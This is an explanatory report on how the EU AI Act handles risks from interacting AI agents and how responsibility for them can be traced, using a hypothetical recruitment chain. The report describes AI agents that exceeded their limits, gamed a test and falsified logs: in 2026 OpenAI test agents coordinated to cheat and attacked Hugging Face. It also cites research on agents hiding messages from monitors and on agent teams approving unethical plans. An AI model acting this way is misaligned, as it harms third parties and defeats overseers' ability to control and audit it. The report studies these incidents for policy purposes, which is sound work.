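# How regulation treats risks from interacting AI agents, and how responsibility for them can be traced

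## Why interacting AI agents are hard to regulate and to trace

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools or other software with little human involvement. Most agents that companies now deploy run on a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots. Software around the model turns its output into actions, such as a web search or a booking, and feeds the results back, so the system plans, acts, observes the outcome and plans again. A chatbot that answers one question and stops does not have this loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, treats the loop as the defining feature of an agent.

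A multi-agent system is two or more AI agents whose actions affect one another, whether one organisation runs them all or several do. The agents do not have to exchange messages. For example, two assistants that edit the same calendar form a multi-agent system, because what one writes changes what the other does next.

An interaction risk arises from how agents affect one another and can't be seen by examining each agent alone. An example from before today's AI agents existed is the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading helped to drive US share prices down and up again within minutes. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey for the Cooperative AI Foundation, that developers still build and test AI systems in isolation. This makes interaction risks hard to regulate, because a regulator would naturally start with one system and the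 company that made it, and every company may be able to show that its own system passed its tests.

### Agents inside one company and between companies

How much anyone can find out about what interacting agents did depends on who controls them. Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations. In the simplest, one organisation runs every agent, such as a software firm whose coding agent hands parts of a job to several others. That organisation sets all the permissions and can keep all the logs. On a shared marketplace or platform, several organisations accept common rules, but each governs only its own agents. On the open internet, agents interact under no common authority, and unfamiliar agents are distrusted by default.

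Tracing an outcome to its source mostly requires good record-keeping when only one agent is involved. When several agents interact, an investigator may have to reconstruct the chain of actions afterwards, and some outcomes have no single faulty step. Tracing is harder still when the agents belong to different companies, because each company logs what its own agent did and may have commercial or privacy reasons not to share those logs, so nobody sees the whole chain.

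Such meetings between agents are still fairly rare. In mid-2026 the companies that Reid and colleagues consulted had many agents but seldom connected them on purpose, and they tightly limited what customer-facing agents could do. Consumers were less careful, and their personal agents had started to appear as "users" of company services. So most of the evidence on how interacting agents fail comes from experiments.

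### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures by what the agents are trying to achieve and by whether people want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but act in incompatible ways. The survey's example is a simulated two-lane road with an ambulance approaching from behind. The researchers further trained one copy of the GPT-3.5 language model on US driving rules, which meant pulling over to the right, and another on Indian conventions, which meant pulling over to the left. When the two shared the road, they blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the extra training. The setup is simplified and the model is old, but each driver correctly followed the rules it had learned, and testing either one only with copies of itself would have found nothing wrong.

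Conflict involves agents with different goals. Hammond and colleagues define it as any outcome that could have been better for at least one party without being worse for another. For example, an assistant might reserve a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. If many assistants did this, restaurants would be fully booked but half empty. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) mentions a similar real case, in which web crawlers competing to download training data from small code-hosting sites accidentally knocked some of them offline.

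Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, usually at the expense of a third party. The standard example is pricing software that learns to keep petrol prices high. Hidden messages are more troubling for tracing, because a log can contain every word the agents exchanged without revealing what they communicated. In an experiment by Motwani and colleagues, described in the survey, one model had to pass a secret to another inside innocent-looking text while an equally capable model monitored them. GPT-4 passed the secret undetected 26 per cent of the time.

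All of these failures can happen with well-built agents. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) states the general point as a small theorem. Suppose that a forbidden outcome, such as sending customer data out of a company, requires both reading the customer database and emailing outsiders. An agent with only one of these capabilities cannot cause the outcome, but two connected agents can if each has a different one. Checking each agent separately therefore does not guarantee that the pair is safe. The counterexample is deliberately minimal and does not show how often real systems fail this way.

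### A team that behaves worse than its members

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), mostly from the AI company Anthropic, gave the same 12 tasks to a single agent and to a group of agents built on the same model, Claude Opus 4.1. In ten tasks, which the researchers based on real enforcement cases, the group acted as a consultancy whose managers, specialists and interns emailed one another and wrote a proposal for a client. One task was to plan how to raise a regional bank's profits, based on the case of Countrywide Financial, which had raised its own through discriminatory lending. In the other two tasks, a group of coding agents wrote software, such as a policy for deciding which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget.

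The groups of agents served the client better than single agents did, but behaved less ethically by the standards to which Anthropic trains the model. Human raters scored 74 of the consultancy proposals for ethics without knowing which kind of system had written them. On a scale from 0 to 1, single agents averaged 0.72 and groups 0.38. Single agents sometimes refused the job outright, which earned them perfect marks, but refusals explain only part of the gap. When the researchers excluded them, about 78 per cent of the gap in an automated grader's scores remained.

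The transcripts suggest a reason. A manager agent split the job into pieces, and any limit it did not write into a piece was not passed on. An agent assigned financial projections worked only on those. Some agents raised ethical concerns, but the others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In one software run, an agent proposed a news recommendation algorithm that maximised misinformation and asked a second agent for approval. The second agent approved it, even though it had written a more balanced algorithm itself.

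It is unclear how far this generalises. With a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap fell from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consultancy tasks and nearly vanished in the sepsis task, but it stayed as wide as before in news recommendation. The GPT models tested showed a gap in only a few scenarios, and GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone. Better models may well shrink the problem, but testing the single agent would not have revealed which task still had the gap. This was also an easy case for tracing, because one operator ran every agent and could read all the emails.

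A group of agents can also produce better results than its members do alone, which makes its results no easier to predict. In *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) had groups of three different language models debate whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. In one group, the gap in accuracy between men and women was 0.108 to 0.115 for each model alone, and 0.133 or 0.136 after a debate, depending on the format. In another group, debate reduced the gap below that of every member. Across 20 groups, some of which judged credit risk instead, the median change in most measures of bias was a slight decrease, but in the worst cases bias rose as much as tenfold. The researchers, most of whom work at the payments company Visa, conclude that such bias "cannot be traced to individual agent components".

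### Traceability, accountability and the problem of many hands

Traceability is the ability to reconstruct from records which agents, people and companies contributed to an outcome, and how. Accountability is a person's or organisation's duty to explain an outcome and bear the consequences for it. Liability is the narrower legal duty to compensate someone for harm.

Traceability, accountability and liability do not always occur together. A company can have a complete log of a harmful outcome without owing anyone an explanation, and a contract can require a firm to pay for a loss whose cause was never established. Still, traceability usually has to come first, because without it there is nobody in particular to ask or to sue. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for auditing incidents in multi-agent systems, notes that existing safety regulation requires companies to record events on the assumption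 that somebody can then reconstruct the incident. That assumption looks doubtful when the agents belong to several companies.

Even a full reconstruction of events may not settle who is responsible. The political scientist Dennis Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute in so many ways to a government's decisions that it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top of the hierarchy or the group as a whole, but Thompson thought that both distort what responsibility means. He preferred to ask whether each person helped to cause the outcome and whether they did so by their own will, and then to examine the excuses relevant to each question. Helen Nissenbaum (1996) applied the problem to computing as one of four barriers to accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*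 (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, revisits all four for machine learning.

AI agents add contributors that cannot be held responsible. Responsibility for what an agent does leads back to the people who trained the model, set its permissions and decided to deploy it. Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue in *The accountability vacuum* that the word "autonomous" hides these people. A company that blames a failure on its agent's autonomous behaviour has not identified anyone responsible, although somebody chose what the agent could do. This argument seems right, but it helps less when the people behind each agent made a reasonable choice, as they may have done in the following case.

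### A rejected applicant

Suppose company A needs a structural engineer. Its assistant asks company B's recruitment agent for candidates. B's agent calls company C's screening agent to sort the applications, and C's agent calls company D's credential checker to verify degrees. Each step is a delegation, in which a person or an agent passes a task, and the authority to carry it out, to an agent.

One applicant is qualified, but her university has changed its name since she graduated. D's checker finds no exact match in the register and returns "not confirmed". C's agent lets through only applicants with confirmed degrees, so she never reaches the shortlist, and nobody at company A learns that she applied.

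| Company | What its agent has to do | What its own logs contain |
|---|---|---|
| A, the employer | Request candidates and present a shortlist | A request to B and a list of names |
| B, recruitment | Collect applications and forward those that pass screening | Her application and a "fail" from C |
| C, screening | Pass applicants with confirmed degrees | "Not confirmed" from D, then a rejection |
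| D, credential checker | Return "confirmed" only for an exact match | One lookup without a match |

All four agents met their specifications. The failure is closest to miscoordination, because every company involved wants A to find a good engineer, but C's agent treats D's answer as "no" when it means "could not tell". The stakes are ordinary, but the EU's AI Act classes recruitment as a high-risk use.

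An investigator may not be able to trace a decision by rerunning the exchange between agents that produced it. In *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated*, Gao and Jiang (2026) had language models screen 600 constructed pairs of a résumé and a job posting in two ways. In one, a single model saw both documents and decided. In the other, one agent held the résumé, a second held the posting, and the two exchanged questions and evidence over several rounds. The exchange let more applications through overall, but it rejected some strong ones that the single model had passed (6 of 192 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 10 of 189 with Claude Opus 4.7). It also passed five strong applications that the single model had rejected. When Gao and Jiang reran these 21 disagreements, only six came out the same every time.

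The two procedures also used different decision rules, so the conversation between the agents may not be why those applicants lost their places. Single-model decisions varied between runs as well. But if the investigator reruns our applicant's case and she passes, that proves very little about why she failed the first time. The investigator needs records made at the time to establish who took part, who authorised each step, what caused the result, and who is responsible for it.

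Finding out who took part means tracing the companies one at a time. Company A dealt with B and may never have heard of C or D. D's log may contain a degree number but no name. The tracing can fail at any step unless each agent carries a label that ties it to a company and all four logs share a reference to the same application.

Knowing who took part does not establish what each party was authorized to do. A asked B for candidates, but it may not have agreed that B could pass applications to C, or that C could send a person's degree details to D. A contract may cover this, or B's agent may have chosen C's service by itself that morning. Reid and colleagues say that when agents create further agents, the new ones should generally receive only a subset of the first one's permissions. Applying a similar rule between companies would require somebody to check permissions at every handover.

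The cause is hard to trace because there are too many candidates. The applicant would have passed if D's checker had known the university's old name, or if C's agent had sent unconfirmed degrees to a person for a second look. If B's agent had asked for reasons along with results, someone might have caught the mistake. The usual test, whether the harm would have happened without a given act, identifies both C and D as causes, and arguably B. To apply it, an investigator needs to know both what messages were sent and how each agent would have responded to different ones, and therefore which version of each agent was running and under what instructions.

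It is hard to say who is responsible for the rejection, because the companies have excuses under both of Thompson's tests. D can say that it rejected nobody. C can say that it relied on D and had no way of knowing about the name change. B left the screening to a specialist, and A did not know that the applicant existed. All these statements are true, and the applicant may know the name of only one of the four companies.

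## The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force in August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. It works mostly as product safety law, like EU law on machinery or toys. A company must show that its product meets certain requirements before selling it, then monitor how the product performs in use. The heaviest requirements apply to high-risk AI systems, a category that covers certain regulated products, their safety components, and systems meant for sensitive uses that the Act lists.

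The Act regulates AI systems and general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, but it has no category for agents. According to the European Commission's guidance page *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and is itself an AI system, so the rules for both apply. If a recruitment firm builds its agent on OpenAI's model, OpenAI has duties for the model and the firm has separate duties for the agent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) argues that legislators deliberately left out particular architectures so that they would not have to update the law whenever the technology changed.

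The Act has no category for multi-agent systems either, so it is hard to tell where one AI system ends and the next begins, especially when agents from four companies handle the same job application.

### How an agent becomes high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk in two ways, which the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out in detail. First, a system is high-risk if it is a product that needs an independent safety check under existing EU law, as many medical devices do, or a safety component of one. Second, a system can be high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, policing and employment. The employment uses include placing targeted job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates.

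Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which the provider defines through its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. This test is hard to apply to agents, because the same software can screen CVs in one office and summarise meetings in another. Under the Commission's draft, a system presented as useful for almost anything is high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes those uses.

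Article 6(3) exempts some systems that serve a listed purpose, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a later assessment, as long as they do not profile people. Adding a human reviewer is not enough to qualify a system for the exemption.

When several AI systems jointly influence a decision about a person, the European Commission's draft also treats them as one system. This includes agents that "coordinate and interact through linked actions", if those actions together serve a high-risk purpose. Without this rule, a company could avoid regulation by splitting a high-risk system into harmless-looking parts. A part stays exempt only if it is genuinely separable and its outputs do not materially influence individual cases.

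In the recruitment example, this rule matters most for company D. Under the draft, D's checker would probably be part of a high-risk system, because C's agent rejects anyone whose degree D does not confirm. That seems right, since the applicant's rejection began with D's check. Taken alone, comparing a degree with a register looks like a narrow procedural task, and the draft mentions a similar function that may be exempt, sorting degrees into standard categories without evaluating them.

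It is less clear who the provider of the combined system would be. Nobody designed it as a whole, and B's agent may have chosen C by itself. If the test is intended purpose, somebody must have intended the combination. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on responsibilities along the supply chain, which may settle this. In *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, a policy brief for the Mila institute in Quebec, Nugteren identifies a further gap. The rule covers agents that serve a high-risk purpose together, but not separately controlled agents whose interaction causes harm without serving such a purpose.

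The Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026. It extended the consultation to 23 July and plans to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy. As of early December, only the draft appears to be public. The final guidelines will not bind the courts, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

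### Who counts as provider and deployer

The Act divides most duties between the provider of an AI system and its deployer, the person or organization that uses the system professionally and under their own authority. Suppose that, of the four companies, A bought a general-purpose assistant from a software vendor, while B, C and D each built the agent it runs.

B and C are then providers, because putting a system into service for one's own use counts as providing it. B is also the deployer of its own agent. It is less clear who deploys C's agent. C runs the software, but B's agent decides whose applications C's agent screens, so either company could be the one using it "under its authority".

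A is the deployer of its assistant, but it would take on the provider's duties if the vendor had excluded recruitment from the assistant's purpose and A used it for recruitment anyway. Under Article 25, those duties pass to a company that makes a system high-risk by changing its purpose. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that the 2026 amendments to the Act require the original provider to help that company by supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. The provider owes none of this if it "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use. A vendor that words its exclusion carefully can therefore avoid both the high-risk duties and the duty to help, leaving an employer that ignores the exclusion with duties it probably can't fulfil.

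Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a tool or service used in it. The agreement must cover the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs in order to comply. (Suppliers of most free and open-source tools are exempt.) C would need such an agreement with D, and B would probably need one with C. This is one of the Act's more useful provisions for interacting agents, because C could use the agreement to find out exactly what "not confirmed" means. But each agreement covers only two companies, and the provision assumes that people negotiate before the systems connect. It gives A no link to D, and it is hard to see how an agent that chooses a service while running could satisfy it.

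| Company | Likely role | Logs it must keep |
|---|---|---|
| A, the employer | Deployer of its assistant, and provider if it changed the assistant's purpose | The assistant's logs, if the assistant is high-risk |
| B, recruitment | Provider and deployer of its agent | Its agent's logs |
| C, screening | Provider of its agent, and perhaps also deployer | Its agent's logs |
| D, credential checker | Supplier to C, and perhaps provider of part of a high-risk system | None, if its checker is exempt |

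### What providers must do before their agents go on the market

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, to reduce them, and to repeat this throughout the system's life. The provider must consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. The Act defines such misuse to include unintended uses that result from interaction with other AI systems (consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A provider must therefore consider how its agent might interact with other AI systems as well as how people might use it.

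C could have foreseen this applicant's problem, because a genuine degree can go unconfirmed if the register is out of date or the university has changed its name. C could also have fixed it by having a person review unconfirmed degrees. Article 9 arguably required C to do so, but only if the wrongful rejection counts as a risk to a fundamental right. That would be easier to argue if such errors mainly affected people with foreign degrees, because they might then be discriminatory. B's position is more difficult, because B would have to know how C's agent treats D's answers.

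Article 15 requires accuracy and robustness. A high-risk system has to be as resilient as possible to errors, including those that arise from "interaction with natural persons or other systems". C's misreading of D's answer fits this description. The accuracy requirement is less useful here, because D's checker and C's agent both met their specifications. Gardhouse and colleagues argue more generally that accuracy presupposes a right answer. An agent that allocates scarce housing assistance, for example, has to balance efficiency, equity and local priorities, and no single allocation is unambiguously correct. They think robustness comes closest to what people want from an agent but is hard to achieve.

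Article 14 requires the provider to design the system for human oversight, so that people can understand its limits, notice anomalies, override its output and stop it. If C employs someone to do this, that person sees a long list of rejections, each with a valid-looking reason. The recruiter at company A can override the shortlist only by choosing differently among the names on it. Each oversees a system that works as designed, and neither sees the misunderstanding between C and D. If the four agents were legally one system, someone ought to be able to oversee and stop the whole chain, but no company has that much control. Nugteren adds that agents may exchange messages too quickly and in too large a volume for people to review.

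Annex IV requires the provider's technical documentation to describe how the system interacts with hardware or software outside it, including other AI systems. C's documentation should therefore describe the requests its agent sends to D and the answers it can receive, and a careful inspector might notice the ambiguity. But the documentation describes a design, so it can't show what happened to one applicant. A provider also can't document behaviour that arises only when its agent interacts with systems it doesn't control, as Nugteren points out.

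### Logs and monitoring once the agents are running

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs should help to identify risks and let the provider and deployer monitor the system. The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Those logs must include when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match, and who verified the result. The Act has no such list for recruitment systems, so the provider largely decides which events to log.

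Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers, but only for logs under their own control. Neither article requires a log to identify the other company's agent, or four logs to share a reference number for the same application. B could keep its records perfectly and still not know why the applicant failed. The Commission's single-system rule does little to change this, because a company can't keep logs it never had.

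The national authority that supervises AI products can demand a provider's logs if it gives reasons. It is the only party that could easily collect the records of both B and C, but it would have to know which companies to ask. B has no general right to read C's logs, so it would need a contract that gives it access. If D's checker were exempt, D might have kept no log.

The applicant can't demand the logs under the Act either, but she has some rights. Article 26 requires deployers to tell people when they use this sort of high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. Under Article 86, she can then ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. These rights would help her a good deal if C had to contact her, because she would learn that C exists. If B counts as the deployer of C's agent, she would have to ask B, which knows only that she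 failed. She can't usefully ask A, which made no decision about her.

The Act addresses interaction most directly in Article 72, which requires providers to monitor how their systems perform after sale. Where relevant, this monitoring must include an analysis of the interaction with other AI systems. C should therefore examine how its agent works with D's. It might notice that the share of unconfirmed degrees from one university had suddenly risen. But few rejected applicants come back to prove they were qualified, so C's own data would contain no obvious errors. To find out how many unconfirmed degrees were genuine, C would need help from D or the universities.

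Nugteren's main criticism of Article 72 is that each provider analyses only the interactions its own system encounters, and the Act has no mechanism for sharing the findings. In the example, D might see that it was failing to match degrees from a renamed university without knowing that anyone lost a job opportunity as a result. C would know who had lost the opportunity, but not why the match failed.

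### Agents that serve no listed purpose

If the same four companies' agents booked business travel instead, almost none of these duties would apply. Nobody would have to assess the risks of interaction, keep logs, design for human oversight, prepare the Annex IV documentation or monitor the agents after sale. The Act would also not require written agreements between suppliers and providers.

Many of the agents now in use fall outside the high-risk category. Nannini and colleagues place most coding, sales, customer-service and personal-assistant agents there, unless they feed into something like a credit decision. The Act's list of high-risk purposes also doesn't include reserving a table at every restaurant in town or setting petrol prices. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an Anthropic experiment in which its model Claude ran an office vending machine. A later version added a second agent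 as "CEO" and did much better in Anthropic's own offices, but lost over $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal* and gave away a PlayStation. These losses were small, but running a shop would not be a listed purpose even if they were larger.

The remaining duties are mainly in Article 50. Providers must make sure that people know when they are interacting with an AI system, and must mark AI-generated content in a way that software can detect. These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, shortly after the Commission published guidelines on them (Piñeiro, 2026, *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*). Nugteren describes the May draft of those guidelines, which counts actions as well as conversation as "interaction". If a provider can't tell whether its agent will deal with a person or another machine, the agent must identify itself as artificial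 wherever it is likely to interact with a person.

This helps a hotel clerk who receives an email from a booking agent, but it doesn't identify the other agents that contributed to the request or require a record of the messages the agents exchanged. Other EU rules still apply, including data protection law and the Act's bans on harmful manipulation, but none of them makes up for the missing record.

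The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. So when a consumer's AI assistant negotiates with a company's agent, the assistant has no deployer. The exclusion is sensible, because individuals could hardly run a monitoring programme, but it leaves the provider as the only company answerable for the assistant under the Act.

The Commission's draft could bring more agents into the high-risk category than the list suggests. If a vendor advertises an assistant for any office task without excluding any uses, the assistant would be high-risk even if most customers used it to book trains. Vendors will probably respond by excluding the listed uses throughout their documents. Nannini and colleagues suggest restricting those uses technically as well as by contract. Otherwise, a customer who uses the assistant for hiring could make the vendor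 subject to the high-risk rules, or at least to a duty to assist.

### Postponed dates and unfinished standards

None of the high-risk duties apply yet. The rules for Annex III uses, including recruitment, were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for regulated products a year later. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It entered into force on 27 July, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*. If C's agent rejected the applicant today, Articles 12 and 19 would not require C to keep a record of it.

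Systems on the market before a cut-off date will come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, though public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. Companies update their agents often, so this exemption may not protect them for long. For example, a provider that replaced the model inside its agent might well lose the exemption.

One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. The Act's requirements are general, and harmonised standards are supposed to turn them into specifications engineers can follow. If a provider follows such a standard, authorities presume that it meets the corresponding requirement. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and the European standards bodies missed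 deadlines in April and August 2025. One standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others were still in development.

The missing standards include those that matter most for interaction. One covers risk management and should require providers to take an agent's autonomy into account. Another covers logging, transparency and human oversight, and is supported by a separate standard on logging. Others cover robustness and cybersecurity, including how to limit an agent's access to tools. Nannini and colleagues, who worked from the drafts of January 2026, report more than 400 requests for changes to the risk management standard alone. They also cite the conclusion of the Future Society, a policy organisation, that the planned standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". Providers can comply without the standards, but they must then work out for themselves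 what Article 9 or 15 requires of an agent that interacts with unfamiliar agents.

### Whether the existing duties are enough

The Commission says the Act's rules apply to agents because its definitions are sufficient to cover them. This doesn't establish that the rules can control what happens between agents, and the Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary".

Nannini and colleagues partly agree. They think the Act already addresses the risks of agents in principle, but that providers need much more detailed guidance to comply. They advise providers to start by listing an agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems, and the people it affects. They also conclude that high-risk agents can't currently meet the requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. On this reading the law is strict enough, but it is unclear whether authorities will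 keep such agents off the market.

Gardhouse and colleagues think the problem lies in the Act's design, which assumes that a system has a clear boundary when it goes on sale, that its risks then stay fairly stable, and that everyone involved has a distinct role. They call this approach artifact-centric because it regulates a model or system, while the risk comes from deploying an agent in a particular setting. They also see a problem of many hands. The model's developer knows the model best but can't foresee which tools an agent will have, while the deployer knows the setting but not the model. Requiring each to disclose what it knows doesn't help much if nobody knows enough.

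The strength of this criticism depends on how the agents came to work together. If B, C and D have an established business relationship, the existing duties could address much of the problem. C can foresee that genuine degrees will sometimes go unconfirmed, Article 25 lets it obtain the details from D, and Article 72 requires it to keep checking. If the agents find one another while running, there may be no contract, no documentation of the other agent and no provider for the combined system. The criticism is right about this second situation, which is still rare, but developers of protocols for connecting agents are preparing for it.

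One proposed reform would classify agents by their autonomy. Nugteren discusses the "Risk Jump" version by Yousefi and colleagues (2025), in which any system above a certain level of autonomy becomes high-risk whatever its purpose. Nugteren wants a finer test that considers whether an agent can start tasks without a prompt and how sensitive its tools are, which would distinguish an agent that can only query a search engine from one with access to bank accounts. Nugteren thinks the Commission should consider making this change under Article 7, which lets it add uses to Annex III without new legislation.

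Article 7 allows the Commission to add uses only within the eight areas already on the list. It could add a new kind of recruitment agent, but a rule for autonomous agents in every field would probably require Parliament and the Council to amend the Act again. They have just amended it to reduce the burden on companies, and some critics think they did too little. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act already demands too much of high-risk systems and that the postponement only delayed the problem. Extending those demands to every capable agent would strengthen this complaint.

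Classifying agents by autonomy would also leave much of the problem unsolved. The agents of B and C are already high-risk, and their logs still aren't linked. Making the travel-booking agents high-risk would help by creating records where none exist now, but the duty to analyse interactions would still cover only the data each provider has.

Nugteren's other main proposal is to require interaction testing wherever a provider can foresee that its agent will meet others. Providers would test how the agent behaves under competitive pressure, when it receives conflicting instructions, and when its counterpart has different goals. Several companies could test their agents together in a shared environment, and providers that had not done such tests would have to disclose this. As evidence that testing agents separately is not enough, Nugteren cites an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt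 (2024), in which two models produced vulnerable software less than 3 per cent of the time separately but 43 per cent of the time when combined. However, the experiment concerned an attacker who combined the models on purpose, so it is better evidence about misuse than about accidents between well-meaning companies.

No provider can test its agent against every possible partner, as Nugteren accepts. Companies also change their agents, and may not want competitors to examine them in a shared environment. But a test can be useful without the real partner. C could easily have replaced D's checker with a few lines of code that returned "not confirmed" for a genuine degree, and seen its own agent reject a qualified engineer. Such a test finds only the misunderstandings that somebody thinks to simulate, however, and D could later change what its answers mean.

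## The EU's rules for model providers and the OpenAI agent incidents of 2026

Under the AI Act, a company that sells a general-purpose model has the same duties whatever its customers use it for, whether screening job applicants or booking train tickets. These rules therefore cover many agents that the high-risk rules leave out, but they bind the company that made the model, not the companies whose agents interact. Their first serious test came in the summer of 2026, after large groups of OpenAI's own agents had communicated without permission and some had attacked another company.

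### What model providers must do

Article 53 applies to general-purpose models of every size, with lighter duties for open-source ones. The provider must keep technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the model's training data. In the recruitment example, company C would learn something about the model inside its own screening agent, but nothing about company D's credential checker.

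Article 51 classifies the most capable models as posing systemic risk, meaning that harm from them could spread widely across the EU. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can also designate models. Under Article 55, providers of these models must also evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks from their development or use, protect them against theft and attack, and report serious incidents. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (2025), by the think tank CERRE, points out that providers of less capable models have no comparable duty to monitor and report.

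The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025, turns these short provisions into detailed commitments. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. The Code comes closer than the Act to naming interaction risks, because its list of model tendencies that can lead to systemic risk includes collusion, miscoordination and conflict with other AI systems. A provider can look for these tendencies by running many copies of its own model together, but this reveals little about how the model will treat unfamiliar agents.

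The Code also calls for each provider to decide who inside the company is responsible for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis of this commitment, lists four responsibilities that a provider must assign: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. This partly addresses the problem of many hands, because providers name the responsible people before anything goes wrong.

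The rules on records are weaker. Providers must document serious incidents, but the Act has no equivalent of Article 12 for models, so providers decide for themselves what to log before an incident occurs.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone, but some of their tasks were impossible. About 1,200 agents found a way to leave one another messages, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Between 8 and 13 July the agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, many about ways to cheat on the test. About 700 agents then took part in an attack on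 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently mainly to find out how the test was scored.

Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to communicate or to attack anyone. METR concluded that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some risked their own tasks to run experiments that would inform the others. One agent acted as a coordinator and, while active, wrote about a tenth of all assignments on the message board. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with the coordinator.

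No person had authorised these delegations, and the agents did not always notice. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that hesitated because its task did not extend to attacking a real company. Another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and carried on, though some agents refused to join in. The go-ahead would look like permission to an investigator who read only that exchange, but the sender had no authority to give it.

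### How long it took to find out

OpenAI took almost two months to understand what was happening. By OpenAI's account, an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using a message board and reaching the internet. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, but the leaders who handled it did not know about the message board or what it meant. The repair happened to erase the board, and the agents built a new one within days. A security alert on 19 July prompted a wider investigation, which on 20 July connected OpenAI's agents to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI then told Hugging Face and disclosed the connection publicly on 21 July.

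The Code's commitment on responsibilities should catch cases like the late-May warning. Someone in the company had the relevant information, but it did not reach the people who could have acted on it.

Hugging Face had discovered the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that the company reconstructed about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. Hugging Face could see what the attackers did on its servers and tell that an AI agent was at work, but it took OpenAI's records to establish whose agents they were and why they had broken in.

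### What investigators could reconstruct

METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. Their two main sources were a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. By matching the two, they could trace a message to the agent that wrote it and then to agents that read it. Most investigators of multi-agent systems will have poorer records than these. METR's team checked a random sample of 100 messages and estimated that the agents in its transcripts had written well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages.

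On the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that its staff had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the limits of this selection in a draft, OpenAI provided nearly 1,200 transcripts chosen more broadly. An investigator with less access, or one dealing with a less cooperative company, might have drawn conclusions from the smaller set.

Even in the larger set, most transcripts were missing a little of the agent's activity, and they gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate the order of events. About 7 per cent contained entries that the agents had falsified. The falsifications METR found were small and obvious, but it could not rule out that agents had altered or deleted other records. This is a problem for rules, such as the AI Act's, that treat logs as evidence of what a system did.

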